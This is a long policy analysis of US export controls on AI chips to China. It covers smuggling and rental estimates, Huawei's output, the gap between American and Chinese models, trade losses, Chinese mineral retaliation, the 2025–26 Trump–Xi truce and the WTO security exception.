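Converting chips to H100-equivalents understates China's position in one respect, because it ignores the fast memory that makes the H20 good at running trained models. The roughly 1.5 million H20s that Chinese companies bought before April 2025 count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents.

Smuggling grew after BIS tightened its limits in October 2023. Gregory Allen of CSIS said in written testimony to Congress in 2025 that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before that change, but that operations were under way by early 2024. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, and estimated that about 140,000 chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a possible range of about 20,000 to 800,000.

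The most detailed estimate of chips diverted to China comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). *Diversion and resale* uses two methods. The first starts with the chips that indictments and press investigations say left the legal supply chain, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and adjusts for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the amount each seemed to trade. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. Combining them gave 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

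That range is wide mainly because the share of smuggling that investigators discover is unknown. Epoch AI assumed they discover about a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but considered anything from 10 to 80 per cent possible. A few large cases account for most of the documented total. In the biggest, prosecutors accuse a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro of directing a 2.5 billion dollar scheme to send servers to China through a sham company in South-East Asia. He has pleaded not guilty, as Fortune (2026) reports. Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded 3.8 billion dollars' worth of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only 0.6 billion leaving for China.

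Amodei expected that smugglers could obtain tens of thousands of chips but not a million. Epoch AI's central estimate for the end of 2025 is closer to a million. FDD thinks smuggling shows the controls are working, since buyers pay large markups for chips that arrive in small, irregular batches without warranties. Some resellers do charge one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. But the claim about small batches seems inconsistent with a case in which prosecutors allege that one front company received billions of dollars' worth of servers.

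By ChinaTalk's figures, renting gave Chinese companies even more computing capacity than smuggling did. It also gave them access to Nvidia's newest chips, and until November 2026 most renting was generally considered legal. Much of the rented capacity is in South-East Asia, including a large cluster that ByteDance uses in Johor, Malaysia. After BIS released its rule on remote access, the president of Tencent said that it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express. His remark suggests that renting mattered a great deal.

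The controls have very likely left China with less computing power, but any estimate of how much less depends on how far we believe Huang, who put the Chinese market for Nvidia's data-centre chips at about 50 billion dollars a year. At 25,000 dollars each, that would buy 2 million H200s, which is more than the entire stock of chips in China. But Nvidia had an interest in a large figure, and there are reasons to think actual purchases would have been lower. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, and Beijing has discouraged dependence on American chips.

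### What Huawei and SMIC can make

Huawei's production has grown quickly from a low base. It reportedly made about 200,000 of its Ascend 910B accelerators in 2024, when Chinese buyers legally received around a million Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that Huawei had $7.5 billion in AI chip revenue in 2025 and expected $12 billion in 2026. On their own, these figures would suggest that the controls have created a strong competitor.

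Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Its most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's best chip will be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's on paper by 2027. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. An Ascend data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 per cent of the computing power of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

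A chip with half the performance of an H100 is still useful. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 mainly used chips of the H100's generation. A Chinese company with enough electricity, money and space can make up for slower chips by buying more of them, but Huawei cannot make enough.

SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's processors, has to use older lithography machines. In a reply to Triolo published by Asia Society, supporters of the controls estimate that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's. Its yield, the share of chips that work, is reportedly about a third of TSMC's.

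Even so, processor supply may no longer be what limits Huawei. In 2025 SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported that Huawei had been relying on a stockpile of processors made by TSMC, without which its output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower. Some of the 904,000 H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk attributes to Chinese companies therefore contain processors from Taiwan. SemiAnalysis expected the stockpile to run out within nine months, but thought that SMIC would by then have more than enough capacity to replace it. Epoch AI now considers high-bandwidth memory the main bottleneck.

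The controls are easier to connect to these shortages than to China's total computing power, because the missing items are the ones the United States and its allies restrict. Without the restrictions, Huawei could have bought Korean memory and ordered processors from TSMC, as it did until 2020, and SMIC could have bought ASML's best machines. Huawei's chips would almost certainly be better, and it would probably find it easier to meet demand. But it might have sold fewer chips, because its Chinese customers could have bought from Nvidia.

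### The gap between American and Chinese models

The best-known comparison suggests that American models are not far ahead of Chinese ones, as they should be if chips were all that mattered. According to the website *US vs China*, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percentage points, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. Most of the narrowing had happened by early 2025. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites the previous year's index for a drop in the American lead from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months.

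This comparison uses a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers. Ordinary users may not notice much difference between two models that both write good letters, even if only one of them can run a long software project. Tests of harder skills show a clearer gap. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, every leading model from 2023 to the start of 2026 was American, and Chinese models were about seven months behind on average. American companies also released more notable models in 2025, 50 compared with China's 30, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026).

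The gap in models is much smaller than the gap in chips partly because good models get cheaper to match over time. If the cost of training a model of a given ability falls to a quarter each year, as Amodei guessed, it falls to about 45 per cent in seven months. A Chinese company could therefore match an American model seven months later with a little under half the computing power. A country with a seventh of its rival's computing power can supply that much to one project by concentrating its chips.

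Another reason is that Chinese companies have been training on American chips. In November 2026 a former OpenAI researcher, Will DePue, and his research group Unemployment Labs published an analysis of Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. A model's weights start as random numbers in a pattern that depends on how many processing units the chip has, and traces of that pattern survive training. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have 148 or 152 of these units and the older H100 family has 132, so researchers can tell the generations apart.

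Mahadik (2026), in *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models*, reports that six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group contain traces of Blackwell chips. Earlier models from the same companies match the H100 family. The method cannot show where the chips were, and the companies may have rented them lawfully in Malaysia or used them for only part of the training. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, the researchers ruled out AMD chips as the source of the pattern in DeepSeek's V4 model.

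If the analysis is right, the small gap between American and Chinese models suggests that the controls before November 2026 did not keep American chips from China's best developers. It is poor evidence that China no longer needs those chips. For someone who wants the largest possible American lead, the controls covered too little, and a stricter rule on renting chips might widen the gap. Triolo and others who think the controls are futile would have a stronger case if Chinese companies had trained these models on Huawei's chips.

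The shortage may be more visible when companies serve their customers. A company can gather enough chips to train one model for a few months, but needs many more if millions of people use it every day. According to the reply to Triolo, the Chinese developer Zhipu limited new subscriptions to its coding product to 20 per cent of the earlier daily number because demand had overwhelmed its servers, and DeepSeek's service often slows down. Successful companies everywhere run short of servers, so this does not prove that the controls are responsible. But Chinese AI executives describe computing power as the main limit on their growth abroad.

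### Fewer developers, but open models

Safety advocates hoped that scarce chips would limit how many organisations can build the most dangerous systems. Ownership of computing power has become more concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle holding 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The controls can explain only a little of this, because these companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and would have outspent nearly everyone else even if China had been free to buy advanced chips.

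The controls also have not confined the leading developers to one country. At least four Chinese companies now release models that compete with American ones. There are still few enough of these companies for a government to send inspectors to each, as Belfield proposed, but only the Chinese government could do it.

The larger problem for this aim is that Chinese companies publish many of their best models' weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without asking the developer, remove its safeguards or train it further for a particular task. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that the best versions adapted by outsiders repeatedly matched or beat the original release on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge.

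Running a model also takes much less hardware than training it. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compares the chips in Apple's MacBook laptops with data-centre accelerators and finds that the laptops can run many advanced and potentially dangerous models. American export controls cover none of these laptops. The largest open models still need a server, and a criminal would need many chips to run thousands of copies. But someone who wants an answer to one dangerous question may need only a laptop or an hour of rented computing time.

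The delay that safety advocates want lasts only until a Chinese company matches an American one and publishes the result, which takes about seven months if the average lag since 2023 is a guide. The lag might have been shorter without controls, so the controls may have added a few months of delay, but nobody has estimated how many.

The controls may also have encouraged open development of AI. Jin and colleagues counted how often developers "forked" language-model projects on GitHub, or made their own copies to modify. In the weeks around major American policy announcements, forks of projects associated with China rose by 0.143 per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American projects. The difference was largest around chip controls. After 2022, Chinese researchers also paid relatively more attention to methods that make models cheaper to adapt and run. Developers who fear losing access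 to foreign chips and software have good reason to prefer a model they can keep and run on modest hardware.

The effect on forks is small, about one extra copy of each project every seven weeks. A popular new model released in the same weeks could also have raised the number. Chinese government plans promoted open collaboration as early as 2015, long before the chip rules, and companies with few foreign customers can use free models to win attention. Jin and colleagues say only that the pattern is consistent with a response to the controls. The evidence that the controls caused this openness is therefore weak, but the controls clearly have not prevented it.

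### What American companies lost

Nvidia's sales to China grew during the first years of the controls, from 5.8 billion dollars in 2022 to 17.1 billion in 2024, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025). But China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 26 per cent in 2021 to 13 per cent in 2024, and to 7.6 per cent in the first nine months of 2025, because sales elsewhere grew much faster.

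If China had kept its 2021 share of Nvidia's sales, Nvidia would have sold it about 40 billion dollars' worth of chips in 2024, 23 billion more than it did. This rough estimate of the loss is probably too high. American cloud companies began spending on AI at a rate that Chinese companies could not have matched under any rules, so China's share would have fallen anyway. Nvidia was also short of chips for much of this period, so some of the extra sales to China would have replaced sales to customers elsewhere.

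The controls cost Nvidia little while demand for its chips is booming. The bank Jefferies expected the remote access rule to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by between 44 billion and 62 billion dollars in 2027, while Kress said that it would not affect total revenue, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Jefferies was estimating the sales at risk, and Kress was relying on a backlog of other customers who would take the chips. Nvidia forecast 130 billion dollars in revenue for the quarter that began in late October, without counting any licensed sales of the H200's family to China, as Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China* reports.

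Unlike Nvidia, many American suppliers have no such backlog. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied American companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls. Around the announcement, these suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 per cent more than expected from the general movement of the market, which wiped out about 130 billion dollars of their combined market value. Their bank lending, profits and employment also fell.

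The suppliers then became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including some the controls did not cover, and the researchers found no sign that they replaced them with customers in the United States or friendly countries. This is the best-designed evidence of commercial harm, because it uses an explicit comparison. But share prices show what investors expected in the days around an announcement, including their fear of further controls. The study also covers many kinds of supplier and ends before most of the AI boom, so its results don't show what the chip rules cost Nvidia.

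The evidence on chipmaking equipment comes from the companies that sell it. CSIS researchers reported in 2025 that many American toolmakers were still selling more to China each year because its chip industry was growing so fast. The companies told CSIS that their sales would have grown much faster if Chinese chipmakers had not been replacing American machines. They know their customers well, but they also want fewer controls, so they probably overestimate the loss.

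None of this evidence shows that the controls have reduced American research on chips. Nvidia's recent profits show that it can easily afford its research without China. Toolmakers depend more on China, and a long decline in their sales there could force them to cut research. Their growing revenue has prevented this so far.

### Did the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

The loss of sales is temporary if American companies can return to China when the controls end. Critics think many of them can't, because the controls pushed Chinese companies to build a complete industry of their own. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* makes the strongest version of this argument. It argues that the controls made Chinese companies want Chinese products, which decades of subsidies had failed to do, though it does not claim that the controls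 created Beijing's ambition.

From 2014 the Chinese government put an estimated 150 billion dollars into the chip industry and aimed for domestic companies to supply 70 per cent of China's chips by 2025. They supplied about 30 per cent. Foreign products were generally better, so Chinese customers kept buying them. Before the controls tightened, Chinese toolmakers had only 10 to 15 per cent of their home market. Once the controls tightened, a factory manager buying an American machine had to consider that the supplier might have to stop providing spare parts. This made a worse Chinese machine the safer choice, and its maker could use the new orders to improve it.

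The share of Chinese-made equipment rose from 25 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent in 2025, and reached 40 per cent for machines that etch wafers and deposit thin films. One Chinese company, Naura, reportedly supplies 60 per cent of certain furnaces that SMIC uses to make 28-nanometre chips. The market research firm TrendForce expected Chinese companies to supply half of the country's AI chips in 2026. A laboratory in Shenzhen has reportedly built an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine with the help of former ASML engineers and parts from old ASML machines, although a laboratory machine can be many years from factory use.

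FDD and the reply to Triolo answer that China's drive for self-sufficiency began long before the controls. China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency a goal of its "Made in China 2025" plan a year later, while the United States did not begin to restrict chips seriously until 2019. They argue that Beijing would have replaced American products as soon as Chinese ones were good enough, and that the controls forced Chinese companies to switch early to weaker and more expensive substitutes, while AI was growing fastest.

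The dates are right, but CSIS does not claim that the controls created Beijing's wish for self-reliance. That wish is older than the controls, while Chinese companies' willingness to pay for self-reliance seems to be newer. Chinese toolmakers' share stayed small for years before 2022 despite a large subsidy programme, then more than doubled, which supports CSIS on this point.

A comparison of this kind can't show how much of the change the controls caused. Chinese toolmakers had been improving for years and might have begun to win orders anyway, and the Chinese government was also telling companies to buy Chinese products. The Chinese share can even rise without any extra Chinese sales. If Chinese toolmakers sell 15 machines and foreign companies sell 85, a ban that stops 35 of the foreign sales raises the Chinese share from 15 per cent to 23 per cent. To isolate the effect of the controls,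 a researcher would need to compare these tools with similar products that no government had restricted, and CSIS offers no such comparison. Its evidence that the controls hurt Chinese production is also weak. It cites a 9.8 per cent fall in Chinese chip output in 2022, but BIS issued its first rule in October, too late to explain most of that year's decline.

Both sides can therefore be partly right, and the answer depends heavily on the period considered. Chinese AI accelerators are still much worse than Nvidia's, and Epoch AI expects that to remain true until at least 2030. That is long enough for Amodei's argument, because he thinks the critical years will be over by then. Chinese products already compete well in equipment for making ordinary chips, which has little to do with training AI. The controls may have driven customers away from American toolmakers in a market that supporters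 of the military case meant to leave open. A factory that has trained its engineers on Naura's furnaces has little reason to switch back if BIS lifts the controls.

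## Can the rest of trade stay open?

The controls affect trade they were meant to leave alone when Chinese factories replace American machines that BIS never restricted. In April 2023 Yellen and Sullivan promised that ordinary trade would continue, and Sullivan cited the previous year's record trade between the United States and China as evidence. By 2025, trade in goods between the two countries was 40 per cent below that record. Tariffs probably caused most of the fall. But China has also answered the chip controls with restrictions on minerals, and the dispute has harmed some companies that never bought or sold an advanced chip.

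### Tariffs and chip controls in the trade figures

The table gives US–China trade in goods, in billions of dollars, rounded to the nearest billion.

| Year | US exports to China | US imports from China | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 151 | 505 | 656 |
| 2022 | 154 | 536 | 690 |
| 2023 | 148 | 427 | 575 |
| 2024 | 144 | 439 | 582 |
| 2025 | 106 | 309 | 415 |

The 2025 figures come from the U.S. Census Bureau, those for 2023 and 2024 from the Office of the US Trade Representative's page *The People's Republic of China*, and the older ones from earlier official releases. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Trade Relations* (2026), imports from China were 23 per cent lower in the first half of 2026 than a year before, and exports were 1 per cent lower. The comparison slightly exaggerates the drop in imports, because the highest tariffs did not begin until April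 2025.

The chip controls restrict what Americans sell, so any damage to other trade should show up first in exports. US exports to China fell by only 7 per cent between 2022 and 2024. Imports fell much more, by 109 billion dollars in 2023 alone, but the controls don't restrict them. American retailers were running down the stocks they had built up during the pandemic, and companies were moving orders to countries such as Vietnam and Mexico, partly to avoid the tariffs of Trump's first term.

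In 2025 Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods, which reached 145 per cent for a few weeks, and China retaliated. The Congressional Research Service reports that US exports to China fell by 26 per cent that year, with drops in cars, beef, chemicals, natural gas and soya beans. Imports from China fell by 30 per cent, with drops in electronics, toys, plastics and furniture, although total US imports rose. Lazzaro (2026) calculated for S&P Global that imports from China fell by only 9 per cent between 2015 and 2024.

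*Trump's tariff wars reshaped US-China trade* (Sun, 2026) reports an estimate by a former chief economist of the US State Department that the trade wars cost American exporters about 90 billion dollars in sales to China in 2025. That is more than twice the fall in sales from 2024 to 2025, so the estimate must also include growth that the earlier tariffs prevented.

By comparison, the highest rough estimate of Nvidia's lost sales to China in 2024 was 23 billion dollars, about a seventh of the fall in total trade in 2025. Most of Nvidia's sales to China don't appear in these figures because the chips go there directly from Taiwan. The trade figures are therefore useful for measuring the effects of tariffs but not those of chip controls. There is no sign in them that the controls closed off other trade in their first two years, but many of the ways that could happen would not show up in this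 data.

Some of the damage is easier to see in companies' decisions. The New York Fed study found that American suppliers dropped some Chinese customers that the controls did not cover. American private equity investment in China also fell, from $140 billion in 2019 to under $1 billion in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. That drop came before Washington's limits on investing in Chinese chip and AI companies took effect in January 2025. Beijing's crackdown on its own technology companies and China's slower growth also gave investors reasons to leave, and nobody has measured how much the fear of further controls added.

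Since 2025, Washington has also limited Chinese technology in connected cars, robots, solar inverters and drones on the American market, citing security. These rules concern data and sabotage, and a government could adopt all of them without controlling chips. But a Chinese drone maker shut out of the American market has little reason to care which policy is responsible.

### "Technology blockade"

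Chinese officials say the chip controls themselves close off ordinary trade. In December 2022, two months after the first rule, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of protectionism, saying it had stretched the concept of national security, abused export controls and obstructed normal trade in chips. The ministry used almost the same words about the remote access rule on 17 November 2026, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry also said the rule departed from an understanding between the two presidents, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead.

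The foreign ministry was blunter the same day. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes its spokesman complaining about "long-arm jurisdiction", the Chinese term for American rules that bind foreign companies. The spokesman also accused Washington of interfering in China's trade with other countries and of "unjustifiably suppressing" Chinese high-tech industries.

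Yellen and Sullivan argued that export controls are compatible with open trade if the list of restricted goods is short. The Chinese complaint is about how much depends on those goods. If AI will affect every industry, withholding the best AI chips holds back every industry, however short the list. Sullivan's own description of computing as a "force multiplier" supports this argument.

Beijing's complaint about "national security" is harder to sustain. China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, lets the government restrict exports for its own security and take reciprocal measures against countries that abuse export controls. A Chinese trade researcher quoted in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) said that China's mineral controls safeguard national security and help prevent instability, which is also what American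 officials say about chip controls.

### Minerals as an answer to chips

On 12 December 2022 China also complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which hears disputes between its members. The United States replied that the WTO should not judge a question of national security, and the case stalled at the consultation stage. China then imposed restrictions of its own. The table lists the main ones and what came just before each.

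| Chinese measure | Preceding event | Likely trigger |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023: operators of critical infrastructure may not buy Micron's chips | Chip controls of October 2022, then talks with Japan and the Netherlands | Chip controls |
| 3 July 2023: licences for gallium and germanium | Dutch rule on lithography machines, published three days earlier | Chip controls |
| 20 October 2023: licences for some graphite | BIS's second chip rule, three days earlier | Chip controls |
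| 3 December 2024: ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | BIS's rule on memory and equipment, one day earlier | Chip controls |
| 4 April 2025: licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | Trump's worldwide tariffs, two days earlier | Tariffs |
| 9 October 2025: much wider rare-earth controls | BIS's rule on subsidiaries, ten days earlier | Probably the BIS rule, with a summit approaching |

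The dates support The Cairo Review in counting the mineral bans as a cost of the chip controls, and they contradict any claim that narrow controls provoked no retaliation. They also support Sullivan's view that the worst retaliation followed the tariffs. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium would cost the American economy about 3.4 billion dollars, a tiny share of its output. Canadian Mining Journal's *Trump leaves Beijing with no rare earth deal confirmed* reports that the rare-earth licensing requirements of April 2025 soon forced some car plants in the United States and Europe to stop work.

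In October 2025 China copied the design of the American rules. A company anywhere in the world would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain magnets and materials if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. China would have reviewed individually any application for use in making logic chips of 14 nanometres or below, a threshold close to the one BIS set for Chinese factories in 2022. Trump responded by threatening an extra tariff of 100 per cent.

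### Weaponized interdependence

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how trade can give governments this kind of power. They observed that many networks grow around a few hubs, because each new user wants to join where most others already are. Banks around the world, for example, send payment instructions through one messaging system, SWIFT. Economists had often assumed instead that trade makes countries depend on one another in many small ways, which leaves nobody in control.

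A government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect", or cut others off from it, which they call the "chokepoint effect". To do either, it also needs suitable laws and capable officials. The United States had all of these for chips, since American software and machines are in practically every advanced factory and BIS had decades of experience with export licences.

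China's leverage is in materials. It refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, the Canadian Mining Journal reports. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites American estimates that China produces 99 per cent of the world's raw gallium and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite. These industries became concentrated in China because it processed the materials cheaply and accepted the pollution, while buyers elsewhere let their own plants close. Before 2023, Beijing rarely used this leverage and was still building the licensing system that would let it choose which foreign buyers to refuse.

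A country that holds a chokepoint doesn't have to answer a restriction with one of similar size or in the same industry. Suppose a car sells for 40,000 dollars and contains magnets worth 100 dollars. If the factory runs out of magnets and has no other supplier, it can't finish the cars. The harm depends on the value of the production that stops, which here is 400 times the value of the withheld magnets. For the same reason, a ban on accelerators can matter so much to China even though it covers only one chip in several hundred thousand.

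The third test in the case for a small yard is that the lost trade should cost little, and that cost therefore has to include possible retaliation. A control on one type of chip may cost American companies a few billion dollars in sales, but retaliation could cost far more, and it would fall on carmakers and farmers who had no say in the control. Sullivan's 2024 list of questions included whether the United States was dangerously dependent, which comes close to asking about retaliation. In *The Tech High Ground* (2026), he writes that China seeks "nodes of leverage" and that fear of retaliation will make it harder for Washington to impose protective measures.

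Using a chokepoint also weakens it, because the targeted country develops substitutes. Chinese companies now buy Naura's furnaces, and the United States subsidizes magnet factories. China mined only 36 per cent of the world's antimony in 2025, so other suppliers could replace Chinese antimony sooner than Chinese gallium. But new refineries take years to build. Sullivan doubts that the United States can end every such dependence, and recommends removing those that would do the broadest and quickest damage.

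### The subsidiaries rule and Nexperia

The Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which set off the last round, was BIS's attempt to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains that the rule also counted owners on the list of military users and certain people under American sanctions, and that it added their shares together. If one listed company owned 30 per cent of a factory and another owned 20 per cent, the factory was covered because their combined share reached the rule's 50 per cent threshold. The rule also applied to indirect ownership, so exporters had to trace shareholders through several layers of companies.

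This reached thousands of companies that nobody had examined individually, including some that made ordinary goods, although BIS could have described it as better enforcement of the same narrow controls.

Nexperia, based in the Netherlands, makes simple transistors and diodes that cost a few cents each and go into almost every car. Supporters of narrow controls say they want to leave chips like these alone. But the Affiliates Rule applied to Nexperia because its sole owner was Wingtech, a Chinese company that BIS had put on the Entity List in December 2024. On 30 September 2025, a day after the rule took effect, the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to give itself power over Nexperia's decisions, saying it feared that technology and production would leave Europe. A Dutch court suspended the company's Chinese chief executive. Court records later showed that American officials had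 told the Dutch in June that he would probably have to be replaced if the company wanted an exemption.

On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's factory in Guangdong, which packaged most of the chips the company made in Europe. Within weeks Honda had cut production in North America and other carmakers were warning of stoppages. China began to exempt civilian orders after Trump and Xi met at the end of October, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November.

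The Affiliates Rule was only part of the cause, since the Dutch had their own complaints about how the chief executive ran the company. But a rule meant to stop listed Chinese companies from getting restricted technology ended up threatening the supply of parts for car windows, even though Washington had not put those parts on any list.

### The truce

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed to suspend their newest measures for a year. China put off its October rare-earth controls, and the United States put off the Affiliates Rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes the two suspensions as an exchange. Both sides also suspended port fees on each other's ships. Trump cut a tariff linked to fentanyl from 20 to 10 per cent, and the US Treasury said China would buy 25 million tonnes of soya beans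 a year. In November China also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

Despite the truce, China still requires licences for the seven rare earths it restricted in April 2025, and in May 2026 its exports of yttrium, dysprosium and terbium to the United States were still about half their earlier level. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of what China offered, such as buying aircraft, beef and soya beans, was normal trade that it had withheld during the talks.

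Washington also delayed tariffs on Chinese chips and ships, and in December 2025 Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. The Congressional Research Service says former officials criticised the administration for negotiating over security decisions to win trade concessions, which they said contradicted past American practice. It also says Washington had got into the habit of delaying its own measures in return for Chinese delays, which could distract officials from older complaints about China's subsidies and market barriers.

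The Affiliates Rule was due to return in November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) postponed it again, until 10 January 2027, the day the rest of the truce expires. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gives no security reason for the delay, such as that the subsidiaries have become less dangerous or that BIS has found a better way to monitor them.

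### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Three days earlier BIS had released its rule on remote access, a large new chip control, so the meeting was a test of whether the rule would end the truce.

Xi greeted Trump at the airport with a hug, which The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* calls a break with nearly five decades of precedent. Neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese account of the talks mentioned AI chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The two sides promised an action plan for stable relations and more cooperation on AI and drugs. Five days later, hours after Nvidia reinstated Huang, China extended the suspension of its mineral ban to 27 January 2027.

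Beijing therefore held back after a rule that may hurt it more than the Affiliates Rule would have. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and a third of what its companies can use to train the most advanced models. Chinese officials may have decided that the truce mattered more than the chips, or they may expect Commerce not to enforce the rule, which ChinaTalk also doubts it will do. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, called Trump the best option for Xi and said that China needed to stop the run of new controls. She thought Beijing should hold off on reimposing its rare-earth controls, because reimposing them would wreck the truce.

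The truce is also short. On 25 November Washington announced plans for new tariffs on its main trading partners over excess factory capacity, including 20 per cent on China, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December. Trade now depends on deadlines a few weeks apart, but a carmaker choosing a magnet supplier has to plan years ahead.

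Trump told Fox News during the trip that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Such sales would follow the old sliding scale, but a week earlier his Treasury Secretary had said that China should get nothing above the H100.

### What the bargaining implies about the reasons for controls

A government that is willing to trade away a control may still have believed in it. The military case for a control depends on weighing harm to security against the cost of lost trade, and China's rare-earth controls raised that cost sharply. An official could sincerely think that the Affiliates Rule was worth having in September 2025 and no longer worth it in November, after car plants had stopped. But then how much technology the United States restricts depends on how much China can hurt American industry, as well as on what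 the Chinese army can do with a chip.

The terms also fit poorly with the military argument for export controls. In December 2024, China banned sales of dual-use items to American military users and sales of certain minerals to anyone in the United States. It later suspended only the general ban on minerals. Washington gave up a measure aimed partly at suppliers of the Chinese army, and in return got minerals that China still forbids American arms makers to buy. Some of those minerals will reach arms makers through civilian suppliers, just as American officials complain that goods sold to civilian buyers in China reach its military.

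For anyone who wants the largest possible lead, the important fact is that Trump did not trade away Blackwell chips. He said after Busan that he had not discussed them, and the ban on them stayed in force throughout. He did give way on a rule against evasion and on an older chip. Sullivan still considers those concessions a serious mistake, and writes that relaxing controls on advanced computing means "voluntarily surrendering" one of the United States' most decisive advantages.

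AI safety advocates don't object to bargaining over the controls, and some want to offer China looser ones. But in return they would ask for inspections or limits on dangerous models. In Busan, Trump accepted minerals, soya beans and a promise on fentanyl. If the US trades away the controls piece by piece for such things, it will have less to offer when a safety agreement becomes possible.

Human rights advocates have the strongest grounds to object to the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, which would have covered the subsidiaries of Hikvision and the other companies that BIS listed in 2019 for their part in repression in Xinjiang. The truce does not address Xinjiang, and a supply of magnets does not make it more acceptable to equip the police there. The advocates' reason for the rule stays the same whatever China offers in trade, so any suspension for trade reasons overrides it.

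Economic nationalists lost too, because the two governments are now trying to increase trade, and earlier summits produced a framework for reducing tariffs on $30 billion of it. The bargaining best fits the view that chips are goods to sell on good terms. It also strains the alliance behind the controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that policy changes in Washington make it hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan. A Dutch minister who has told ASML that a machine is too dangerous to sell needs to know that Washington will not approve something similar after a summit.

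### The security exception in trade law

The WTO's main agreement on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, generally forbids members to ban or restrict exports and requires them to treat one another alike. A ban on selling accelerators to one country appears to break both rules. The American defence is Article XXI, which lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, if the action concerns:

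- nuclear materials
- trade in arms, or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment
- a war or other emergency in international relations.

The United States reads "it considers" to mean that each government judges for itself and no one may review its judgment. On that reading, it makes no difference how narrowly a measure is aimed, because the WTO would have to accept even a ban on furniture if a government called it a security measure.

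WTO panels have rejected the view that governments can judge for themselves whether an emergency justifies trade restrictions. In 2019, a panel ruling on Ukraine's complaint about Russian restrictions on goods passing through Russia held that it could decide whether an emergency existed. It also required governments to act in good faith and explain the interest they were protecting, though they could explain less the closer the situation was to war. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine clearly qualified as an emergency. In December 2022, the month China complained about the chip rule, panels found against the United States over its steel and aluminium tariffs and its labelling rules for goods from Hong Kong, because they saw no emergency grave enough to justify either measure. The US government rejected both rulings.

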